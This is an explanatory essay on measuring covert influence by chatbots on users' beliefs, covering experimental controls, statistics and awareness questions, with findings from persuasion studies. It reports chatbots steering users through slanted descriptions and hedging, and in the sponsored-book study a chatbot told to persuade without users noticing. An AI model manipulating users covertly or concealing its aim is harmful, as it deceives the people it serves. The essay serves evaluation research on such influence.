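# Measuring covert influence by conversational AI on users' beliefs

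## What covert influence means and what would count as detecting it

A chatbot influences a user covertly when a conversation changes what the user believes or chooses and the user does not recognise that it did. Developers and governments now run large experiments on how much chatbots can influence people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen) reports on work with nearly 100,000 people by a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. It is harder to measure whether users notice the influence, and many of the methods for doing so come from older research on persuasion and self-knowledge.

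Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her city should build a tram line or add bus lanes. She leans towards bus lanes and does not know that the company running the chatbot has instructed it to favour the tram. The chatbot never recommends the tram, but it gives it a warm paragraph about quiet streets and reliable timetables. It gives bus lanes two flat sentences and adds that their results vary a good deal between cities. All of this is true. By the end, she thinks the tram is probably the better idea. If someone asked, she would say that the chatbot had been balanced and that she had never felt strongly about buses. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), chatbots given the task of promoting sponsored books used the same technique, describing rival titles flatly and hedging about them.

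She has missed the aim, because she does not know that the chatbot had a preferred answer. She has missed the steering, because she read the caveat and the lopsided descriptions without seeing their effect. She has also missed the change in her own mind. These failures can occur separately. A customer may know that a shop assistant wants to sell her something and still not spot the remark that persuades her. A reader may notice a slanted sentence and wrongly believe that it did not change her opinion.

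### Lying, open persuasion and accidents

A chatbot can influence someone covertly without lying, and a lie that the user sees through is not covert. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. The tram conversation may leave a false overall impression, but it contains no false statement, so a fact-checker going sentence by sentence would pass it.

Open persuasion differs from covert influence in what the user can see. In what Akbulut and colleagues call rational persuasion, the goals are transparent and the other person gets facts and reasons to scrutinise. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, likewise observe that a persuaded person generally knows that someone is trying to change their mind. They define covertness by how unaware a person is of the ways an AI system is trying to change what they do, believe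 or want. Covertness therefore comes in degrees, and a user can be partly aware of the attempt.

Many writers treat hiddenness as the mark of manipulation, though some do so loosely. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against linking the two very closely. Covert influence, as defined above, is more neutral because it requires neither harm nor bad motives, and a user can be just as unaware of a benevolent aim as of a harmful one. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 people talked with chatbots that had hidden incentives, and each incentive came in a harmful version and a prosocial one.

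Influence is covert if the user doesn't notice it, whether or not anyone intended it. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, and that training a system on approval or clicks can reward manipulation that no designer asked for. An evaluator who tests only chatbots with secret instructions will miss this unintended influence. *DeliberationBench* (2026) instead tested models close to their default state. Their only instruction was not to disclose the model's name or company, and a comparison group chatted about travel.

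### Effect and awareness

To call a conversation covertly influential, an evaluator has to show that the user's belief changed and that the user did not notice the steering. Each condition can be met or not, which gives four possibilities.

| | User noticed the steering | User did not notice the steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief moved** | Recognised influence, as in open persuasion | Covert influence |
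| **Belief did not move** | An attempt that the user saw and that had no effect | No attempt, or one that failed unseen |

Studies of persuasion usually measure stated attitude change, the difference that a conversation makes to people's answers to opinion questions. This measure can show whether a chatbot influenced its users, but not whether they noticed. Suppose two chatbots each move their users 8 points towards the tram on a 100-point scale, and 70 in 100 users of the first say it was pushing the tram, compared with 5 in 100 users of the second. An opinion survey would give identical results for both. Asking users whether they noticed any steering can't show that covert influence occurred, because users of a chatbot that steers nobody will also correctly say that they noticed nothing.

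The column is a little too simple. A user who noticed the slant and thinks she resisted it, but whose belief shifted anyway, will count as aware if the evaluator asks whether the AI was biased and as unaware if the evaluator asks whether her belief changed. It is better to ask both questions and report the answers separately.

The row is harder to fill in than it looks, because influence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Gausen defines it that way: the person believes, feels or does something that they would not have believed, felt or done without the AI system. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, write the effect on person $i$ as

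$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

which, applied to a chat, makes $Y_i(1)$ the person's opinion after the conversation and $Y_i(0)$ the opinion that the same person would have held without it. Nobody can observe both. The standard remedy is random assignment. The evaluator lets chance decide who talks to the steering chatbot and who has a control conversation, a chat of similar length without the influence under test. Chance makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their average answers estimates the average of $\tau_i$. An evaluator can therefore say that a chatbot moved a group by 8 points on average, but not that it moved this particular woman by 15.

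### Why users are poor witnesses

The easiest way to fill in the whole table would be to ask people whether the chatbot changed their mind, and how. These questions usually use a self-report scale, on which people describe themselves by choosing a number. For instance, in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians rate after each of four weekly chats how much the conversation had altered their views. A slider like this records perceived change, and there is a long record of perceived change differing from actual change.

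In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people can be unaware of the thing that influenced them, of their own response, or of the link between the two. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

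A second study is closer to chat because the influence came through words. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the share of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. To check these reports, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number influenced, which was the difference in target answers between students who had seen the cue and those who had not. This awareness ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence that had clearly occurred, while for others far more people reported one than the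 cue could have affected. Similarly, an evaluation of a chatbot can find a plausible number of users reporting influence even though they are not the users it influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own responses by judging which causes seem plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering the actual cause. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows supported this. Readers of a job application rated the applicant and then reported how much each of five facts about her had swayed them, while outsiders who had seen only a summary of each fact guessed its effect. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much readers liked her, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about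 as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. If they are right, users will report steering when it is conspicuous and looks like the sort of thing that changes minds, as when a chatbot urges someone to support the tram. Two flat sentences about buses meet neither condition, so users may not report them.

People also misremember their earlier opinions. Bem and McConnell (1970), whose experiment Nisbett and Wilson describe, had students write an essay against their own opinion. Students who feel they chose freely to write such an essay tend to move towards the view it argues for. Bem and McConnell asked about present attitudes, but also about what the students' attitudes had been a week earlier. Students in the control group remembered correctly, while those whose attitudes had shifted substantially reported that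 they had thought the same all along. Goethals and Reckman (1973) found the same effect in live argument, which is closer to a chat. A fellow student, briefed by the researchers, persuaded most of a group of school busing supporters to oppose it. The supporters then recalled having been, on average, opponents from the start, even though the researchers had told them that they had the original answers and would check.

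More recently, Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, measured this error in 128 students selected for their firm views on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. After 7 to 11 weeks, each student read a randomly assigned text arguing for or against its effectiveness. On a nine-point scale where lower numbers mean holding more firmly to one's original side, students who read the opposing text moved from 2.23 to 4.02. They recalled having started at 3.58, so they remembered only 0.44 points of a 1.79-point change. Ordinary forgetting accounts for some of this, since students who read a text on their own side also misremembered their starting point, but by 0.42 points rather than 1.35. All the students knew in advance that the text would be one-sided, so a person can know a text's aim and still fail to notice the change in their own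 belief.

The same figures show how random assignment helps separate a text's effect from other changes. Students who read the agreeable text also moved 0.42 points towards the middle (people picked for extreme answers tend to give milder ones next time), so the opposing text accounts for about 1.37 of the 1.79 points. To compare this effect with one on a 100-point scale, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers, a measure of how much they vary between people. The SD of the final answers was about 1.7 points, so the effect was roughly 0.8 SD.

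Asking people directly whether their views have changed can also produce misleading answers. In a 2017 poll of 575 Alabama voters, 29% said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore. Graham and Coppock argue that these voters were saying that they supported him anyway. In their experiments, people exaggerated change substantially less when they could state how much they supported something before answering whether their support had changed.

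Users' reports still have some value as evidence. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some of their subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that the experiments deliberately used situations where people were expected to be wrong. Critics later faulted their statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-application experiment found evidence that people did have some access to their own reasoning. Johansson, Hall and colleagues wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that researchers constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson's paper, but no experimental programme carried it on. Hynie, O'Hagan and colleagues reviewed 108 newer studies in *"I must have been confused." Thinking about thinking in refugee status decision-making* (2026) and found that people are rarely wholly unaware of how they reach decisions, though their accounts can be inaccurate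 or incomplete. An evaluator should therefore collect users' accounts and check them against other evidence.

### Three tests for a proposed measure

A measure of covert influence should respond when influence occurs, so scores should differ between users whom a chatbot steered and users who had a control conversation. A demand effect can also produce this difference, because participants who rate trams, discuss trams and rate trams again may guess what the study is looking for and answer accordingly. Researchers propose some measures of what went on in the user's mind, such as immersion or silent disagreement, as mediators, which are variables through which the conversation produces its effect. A correlation with the outcome does not prove that a variable plays this role. In the book experiment, hedging about rival titles was correlated with more sponsored choices, but the researchers did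 not control when the models hedged. Salvi and colleagues therefore could not rule out that something about some conversations made both hedging and sponsored choices more likely.

**Does the measure separate noticed from unnoticed influence?** A good test compares conspicuous steering with hidden steering that moves people equally far. Stated attitude change fails this test because it is the same in both cases. Asking users directly whether they noticed the influence may work better, but Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed them can itself nudge them towards yes. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, users' answers are no evidence that they noticed anything if outsiders who read only a short description of the chat can guess its influences as accurately as the users report them.

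A measure of covert influence must work in ordinary chat. Automated tests of a model's output are inexpensive to run, but Akbulut and colleagues argue that they cannot show whether manipulation succeeds, since that depends on a human changing their view. Tests with simulated users depend on how closely the simulation matches real users. Scales for narrative transportation and counterarguing measure real people, but they are best suited to stories and one-way messages, whereas a chat may have no plot and lets the user object out loud. The measure must also not change the conversation. Asking users about steering halfway through makes them look for it, so the rest of the chat is no longer ordinary.

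## Establishing that a conversation changed a belief

Suppose the woman in the tram conversation rated the tram 40 out of 100 beforehand and 55 afterwards. The chatbot may have caused the 15-point change, but she may also have remembered a pleasant tram ride, read the question more carefully the second time, or put the slider in a slightly different place. People often change their answers for such reasons. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 17.4% of the control group gave a different answer on a seven-point scale the second time, and 6.4% switched between being for, against and neutral. Among people who reflected on the topic with an AI's help, 30.1% changed their answer. Presumably about 17% of them would have done so without the AI, so more than half of the changes may have had nothing to do with it, and nobody can tell which changes those were.

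The evaluator asks everyone for their opinion, randomly assigns them to a steered group or a control group, runs the conversations, then repeats the questions and compares the two groups' later answers. She analyzes everyone in their assigned group, including people who typed two words and people whose chatbot refused to argue, because users who stay with a chat differ from users who give up on it. The result is an average, which can hide changes in individual users' beliefs. If a chatbot moves half its users up 10 points and the other half down 10, its average effect is zero, though answers will be more spread out in the steered group than in the control group.

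### Choosing the control

The choice of control group determines which effect the experiment measures. In the invented figures below, users of the tram chatbot finish at 51 on average, and four possible control groups finish at different averages.

| What the control group does | Average afterwards | Gap to 51 | What the gap contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no chat | 42 | 9 | Everything about the conversation, including the experience of talking to an AI |
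| Chats with the same model about travel | 43 | 8 | Thinking about transport, the information and the slant |
| Discusses transport with the unmodified model | 46 | 5 | The instruction to favour the tram |
| Reads a fixed text with the same slant | 48 | 3 | Whatever a conversation adds to a text |

The easiest control group to run is one that has no chat. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) tested how conversations with language models affected American voters, and its control group answered five political questions instead of chatting. With this design, the groups differ in more than exposure to persuasion, because only one has spent several minutes typing to a chatbot.

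If the control group chats with an AI about an unrelated topic, the two groups no longer differ in whether they used a chatbot. *DeliberationBench* had its control group chat about travel because six of its twelve topics concerned how people and chatbots interact, so using a chatbot at all might have taught participants something relevant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise gave its control group an AI that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. But people who chat about an unrelated topic don't spend that time thinking about the one being tested, and thinking about a topic can change a person's mind without any steering by the AI.

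An evaluator can separate the effect of steering from the effect of thinking about the topic only if the control group discusses the same topic with a model that nobody has told to steer. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) did this by comparing a liberal and a conservative chatbot with a neutral one. But the neutral model may influence people too. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, researchers removed the AI's instruction to persuade but let it keep supplying facts and counterarguments, and belief still fell by 11.62 points. The difference between this version and the persuasive one was about half a point, well within the margin of error. An evaluator who had used the facts-only model as the control would have wrongly concluded that the persuasive model did almost nothing, because the comparison measures only the effect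 of the instruction to persuade, not the effect of the conversation.

When the worry is unintended influence, the unmodified model is what's being tested, so the control has to be an unrelated chat. An evaluator who can run two controls should probably use both an unmodified model and an unrelated chat, which would show how much the tram conversation changed people's beliefs in total and how much of that change came from the hidden instruction.

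Comparing a conversation with a fixed text tests whether the back-and-forth matters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, found that a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. Argyle (2025) found that interaction with an AI had little more effect than a single generic message. Hackenburg's comparison is much larger, but a conversation can include many more claims than a 200-word message, so the extra 3.6 points may not come from the interaction itself. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) partly addressed this problem by combining overlapping content from several models' replies into one fixed text for each dilemma.

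### Using the earlier answer

Even with random assignment, the tram group may happen to start a little keener on trams. The evaluator corrects for this by fitting a regression, an equation that predicts each person's later answer from their group and their earlier answer:

$$Y_i^{\text{after}} = \alpha + \tau T_i + \beta Y_i^{\text{before}} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 for people who talked to the steering chatbot and 0 for the control group, $\tau$ is the average effect, $\beta$ describes how far later answers follow earlier ones, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unexplained remainder. Suppose the tram group started 2 points higher than the control group and finished 9.6 points higher, and $\beta$ is 0.8. The initial difference accounts for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, which leaves an effect of 8 points.

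A simpler method subtracts each person's earlier answer from their later one and compares the average changes. It is also unbiased, but less precise. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two answers, and the answers vary equally before and after, regression multiplies the original variance (the square of the SD) by $1-\rho^2$, while subtraction multiplies it by $2(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.8 these factors are 0.36 and 0.40, so the choice hardly matters. At 0.3 they are 0.91 and 1.40, so subtraction is less precise than ignoring the earlier answer.

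The equation may include other facts that the evaluator collected before the conversation, such as age or political party, but it should not include anything from during or after it. For instance, people may have enjoyed the chat because it persuaded them, and adjusting for enjoyment would then remove part of the effect.

Regression cannot fully correct for the loss of participants who leave before the final questions. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some signs that the losses differed between conditions. They reran their analyses using each missing person's earlier answer in place of the later one, which assumes that the conversation had no effect on anyone who left. Their main results held.

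### The standard design at scale

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the largest use of this design. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they collected 76,977 sets of answers from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant rated a political issue on a three-item scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Those in the main treatment groups then talked for two to ten turns with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Afterwards everyone answered the three items again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

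The average persuasive condition moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to the control group. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8 points, and an August 2024 version of about the same size by 8.6. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it personal information about the user added less than half a point. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

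*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The experiments covered only two issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants who live in the state. Most of the control group watched an unrelated 30-second video, but some saw a blank page because the campaign advert they were meant to see did not load. The main outcome was the share of people on the chatbot's side afterwards.

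In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real advert. They also raised opposition to the minimum wage by 13.6 points. The experiment had no advert to compare with on that issue, so the researchers used a result from their earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (2025). An advert in that study had an effect of 9.7 points, but the estimate fell to 5.9 when the researchers reweighted the old sample to resemble the new one. An effect measured in one group of people can be a poor estimate of the effect in another, even when the surveys are nearly identical.

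In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against what the participant already thought. On balance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to the other side, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. These averages are uncertain, mostly because the effects varied so much between issues and directions. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) was 5.1 points for Claude and 3.0 for Grok. The gap between Claude and Grok is much clearer on the minimum wage alone, where Claude moved 16.7% and Grok 10.7%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points.

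Chen and colleagues used the instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg's team and found no overall benefit. The instructions reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an effect size measured with one model and one set of instructions will hold if either changes.

### When nobody asks the model to persuade

These large effects come from open persuasion. In a sample conversation published by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot introduces itself as an AI designed to persuade people on policy. The wider literature has the same emphasis. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, reviewed dozens of experiments made public between January 2022 and October 2025, but included only those in which a model generated text intended to persuade. Far fewer experiments cover users who ask a chatbot for information.

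*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to the tram case, although it used texts instead of conversations. In it, 1,912 Americans read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write either as a historian and teacher or from a liberal or conservative point of view. All the summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a five-point scale from extremely conservative to extremely liberal.

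Readers of GPT-4o summaries written without any instruction to slant them were 0.14 SD more liberal than readers of Wikipedia. Readers of deliberately liberal summaries were 0.28 SD more liberal, and readers of deliberately conservative ones were 0.13 SD more conservative. The default summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. Because the control group read Wikipedia, the 0.14 SD is the gap between two accounts, and we can't tell from it which one moved people away from what they would have thought after reading nothing. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) did include a control group that saw no summary, and participants who saw one also moved towards its stance.

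### What stated answers miss or distort

All these effects are differences in what people say about their opinions, so they could reflect demand effects, where participants give the answers they think the study is looking for. The risk is greater when the control group has chatted about an unrelated topic such as holidays, because only the steered group then has grounds to guess the study's purpose. A control group that discusses the same topic with an unmodified model will have about the same grounds for suspicion, which is another reason to include one.

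Participants' knowledge of the hypothesis may be a smaller threat than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites Mummolo and Peterson (2019), who found that telling participants the hypothesis did not alter the effects in tests with over 12,000 people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), an AI writing assistant with a hidden opinion about social media shifted participants' views, and the researchers afterwards asked them what the study was about. Most believed it concerned opinions on social media or how people use writing assistants. An evaluator can easily ask the same question, as long as it comes after all the opinion questions.

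Another way to check for demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, is to see whether the treatment also raises other self-reports that participants might exaggerate to please. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) was open to demand effects because participants knew from the outset that the study concerned social media creators. When asked about its purpose, 73% listed understanding how creators affect political attitudes as one of the motives. Participants trying to please might also have exaggerated how much they voted or protested, but the treatment did not raise those reports. Self-reports can still be badly wrong when demand does not explain the result, and official records showed that 28% of participants said they had voted when they had not.

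Asking people for their view before the conversation can also make them less likely to change their answer afterward. A woman who rated the tram 40 ten minutes ago may repeat that rating to seem consistent, and the experiment will then understate the effect. Hackenburg's participants had also written out their reasons before the chat, which may have committed them further to their first answers. Chen and colleagues placed their two target policies among questions on guns, abortion and other topics, which makes any single answer harder to remember. An evaluator can also ask the first questions some days earlier, or skip them for a random half of the participants and see whether the effect is larger in that half.

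Influence can also be hidden when users start near the top of the scale. If half the users start at 95 out of 100 and half at 60, a chatbot that would push everyone up 10 points can move the first half by only 5, so the average effect is 7.5. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the ten issues for their first set of conversations partly because public support for them was moderate. Starting beliefs also affect comparisons between studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. A study that recruits only opponents will therefore report larger effects than one that recruits everybody, even with the same chatbot.

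A single question measures belief change only coarsely, and how its answers are scored can change the ranking of models. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, Grok 4 had a larger effect than GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage, 12.7 points to 11.7, when they counted how many people took the chatbot's side. On the full five-point scale, GPT-4.1 had the larger effect, 0.52 to 0.46, because that scale also registers people who changed their answer without changing sides.

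Measuring a belief with several questions instead of one reduces noise. If 60% of the variance in answers to one question reflects real differences in opinion and the rest is chance, the question has a reliability of 0.6. The average of three equally reliable questions has a reliability of 3 × 0.6 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 0.82. Noise makes an effect look smaller in SD units, so a true effect of 0.30 SD would appear as 0.23 with one question and 0.27 with three.

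The questions must also cover the beliefs that the chatbot might change. The tram chatbot spent much of its effort making buses sound dull, so survey questions only about trams could miss much of its effect. Questions about whether people agree with a view can also miss a loss of confidence in it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the AI failed to strengthen views even when researchers instructed it to. Opinions may also be a poor guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

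### How many people to recruit

Small effects need large samples. With $n$ people in each group, and answers in SD units, the standard error of the difference between the groups is $\sqrt{2/n}$. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To achieve both, the true effect $d$ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Rearranging gives the number of people per group:

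$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

If the analysis adjusts for an earlier answer that has correlation $\rho$ with the later one, the evaluator multiplies this number by $1-\rho^2$, which is 0.36 when $\rho$ is 0.8. The largest and smallest effects below come from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which compared one overtly persuasive conversation with eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

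| Effect to detect | People per group, later answer only | With an earlier answer correlated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one overt conversation) | 121 | 44 |
| 0.14 SD (ordinary AI history summaries) | 800 | 288 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of stealth persuasion) | about 13,600 | about 4,900 |

Halving the effect size that a study needs to detect quadruples the sample it requires. An evaluator who plans for the effects of open persuasion will therefore recruit far too few people to detect the smaller effects of hidden influence. Even Shu and colleagues' experiment was fairly small for this purpose. If their four groups were equal, each had about 480 people. With groups of that size, a simple comparison of later answers has only a 58% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD.

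The formula also shows which effects a null result can rule out. With 500 people per group and a correlation of 0.8, an experiment can reliably detect effects down to about 0.11 SD, or 2.7 points on a 100-point scale where answers have an SD of 25. If such an experiment finds no effect, the chatbot could still be shifting users' answers by a point. The evaluator should report the range of effects that the data allow rather than say that the chatbot had no influence.

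## Finding out whether users noticed

The evaluator now has to find out whether the tram chatbot's users noticed its influence. Users can miss the chatbot's aim, its slant or the change in their own views, and they may notice one but not the others. She therefore needs more than one awareness measure, which is a question or test that checks whether users noticed.

The order of the questions matters because each one hints at what the study is testing. A user who reads "Did the assistant favour one option?" learns that it might have, and may answer later questions with that in mind. The awareness questions therefore come after all the opinion questions, starting with the least revealing. The control group answers them too, because some people will report steering that never happened.

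### What was the study about?

The first question is open-ended, such as "What do you think this study was about?", with no hint of steering. If a user answers that the researchers wanted to see whether the AI could talk people into backing the tram, she worked that out without help.

An answer that doesn't mention bias is much less informative than one that does. When asked what the study was about, many people will just type "public transport", including some who thought the chatbot was slanted but didn't connect this with the study's purpose. A second open question, "How would you describe the assistant's answers?", gives them another chance to say so before anyone mentions bias. Whoever sorts the replies should not know which chatbot each person used, because a vague phrase like "it had its opinions" looks more like suspicion to someone who knows the chatbot was steering users.

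### Was the assistant biased, and towards what?

The evaluator should next ask users a yes/no question about whether the assistant was biased, and then ask them to name what it favoured. The book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows why both questions are needed. The participants were 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored.

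One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the first chatbot group, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the second, the researchers told it to persuade users to pick the sponsored books without ever mentioning the sponsorship. The third group got the same persuasion, along with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. In the fourth, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade subtly enough that users wouldn't notice.

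Afterwards everyone said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who answered yes picked out the favoured books from a list of everything they had seen.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Accuracy of those who reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
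| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat with persuasion and concealment | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

A person's accuracy is the proportion of the books they named that really were sponsored. The detection score averages accuracy over the whole group, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero. With ordinary persuasion, 22.3% reported bias and their average accuracy was 80.1%, which gives a detection score of 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179. The score is low mainly because about 78% reported no bias. Most of those who did notice bias knew which books the chatbot was promoting.

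The naming question helps filter out unfounded suspicion. Nearly 12% of the search group reported bias, but those who did named sponsored books barely more often than the 20% expected from guessing. The yes/no question alone could not reliably distinguish the concealment group, where 14.6% reported bias, from the groups that only saw sponsored books first. The detection score could, because people in the concealment group who reported bias were usually right about its direction.

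Random guessing is a lenient standard here, though, because a suspicious user with no idea what the chatbot was doing might name the book she had chosen. About 61% of users in the ordinary persuasion group chose a sponsored book, so this guess would have been right that often. Their actual accuracy of 80.1% is clearly higher, so they had probably noticed something in the descriptions.

The instruction to hide its intent roughly halved the detection score, from 17.9% to 9.5%, but it also cut sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%. The two groups therefore differ in how much the chatbot influenced them as well as in how well it hid its influence. Dividing the rise in detection by the rise in sponsored choices is one way to allow for this, much as Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of people who reported an influence by the number it affected. Compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored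 books first, ordinary persuasion raised the detection score by 14.3 points and sponsored choices by 34.4, a ratio of 0.42. With concealment, the rises were 5.9 and 13.8 points, a ratio of 0.43. Both ratios are rough, but they suggest that the concealing chatbot escaped notice largely by persuading less, which the detection scores alone would not show.

Salvi and colleagues also checked whether people kept their choice once they knew about the sponsorship. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear differences between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot only listed sponsored books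 first, and by 1.2 points in the search group, which could easily be chance. In the ordinary persuasion group, 26 people switched from the book to the dollar and 5 switched from the dollar to the book.

This drop is better evidence of how people react to finding out what the chatbot was doing than of how much they had missed. The explanation should not have changed the minds of people who already knew, but the drop was just as large, at 5.0 points, among people who had seen a warning and labels throughout. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the explanation, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, told these people more than the labels had. Hearing about manipulation may also put people off a book, whatever they had noticed before.

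### How much did your view change?

The evaluator can next ask users to estimate how much their view changed. It works best to use the same scale as the opinion questions and include a direction, with a question such as "How many points did the conversation move you, and towards which option?" The evaluator can then compare the answers with the measured effect, but only for whole groups, because nobody knows the true effect on an individual. Suppose the tram chatbot's users report an average move of 3 points towards the tram, the control group reports 1 point, and the measured effect is 8. After subtracting the control group's 1 point, users have accounted for 2 of the 8 points.

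The control group's estimate matters because people can feel influenced when their views haven't measurably changed. *Perceptions versus Reality* (2024) studied 1,169 Americans who discussed divisive issues with a supporter of the other side on DiscussIt, a mobile app for anonymous chats. Participants were more likely to say their partner had influenced their opinions if the partner told personal stories, and less likely if the partner offered evidence. Neither stories nor evidence predicted any measured change in attitudes.

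The partners in that study were people, not chatbots. The researchers also did not control who told stories, so the study doesn't show that stories make people feel influenced. If stories from chatbots do have that effect, users' estimates of influence could rank chatbots in the wrong order. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructing a model to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive. Users of such a model might report less influence than users of a less persuasive one that told moving stories.

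Users may also misjudge how much the chatbot's stated position changed, which is easy to confuse with misjudging their own change. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans for a study of debates on 50 controversial topics. Some participants debated a topic with GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side, and others debated a version that also had personal information about them. The control group read a fixed statement against their view.

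The participants hardly changed their views. On a five-point scale, the answers of people who talked to the standard chatbot shifted by an average of 0.87 points in either direction, compared with 0.75 in the control group, a difference well within the margin of error. The chatbot changed its position more, by about 1.2 points on average, when the researchers had it rate its own view after the debate. The gap between user and chatbot shrank from 3.46 to 1.71 points, mostly because the chatbot's position shifted towards the user's.

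Participants then rated how similar the chatbot's position had been to theirs at the start and at the end. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people greatly underestimated how much the gap between themselves and the chatbot had narrowed. This provides little evidence about whether people notice changes in their own views, because participants' views had barely changed.

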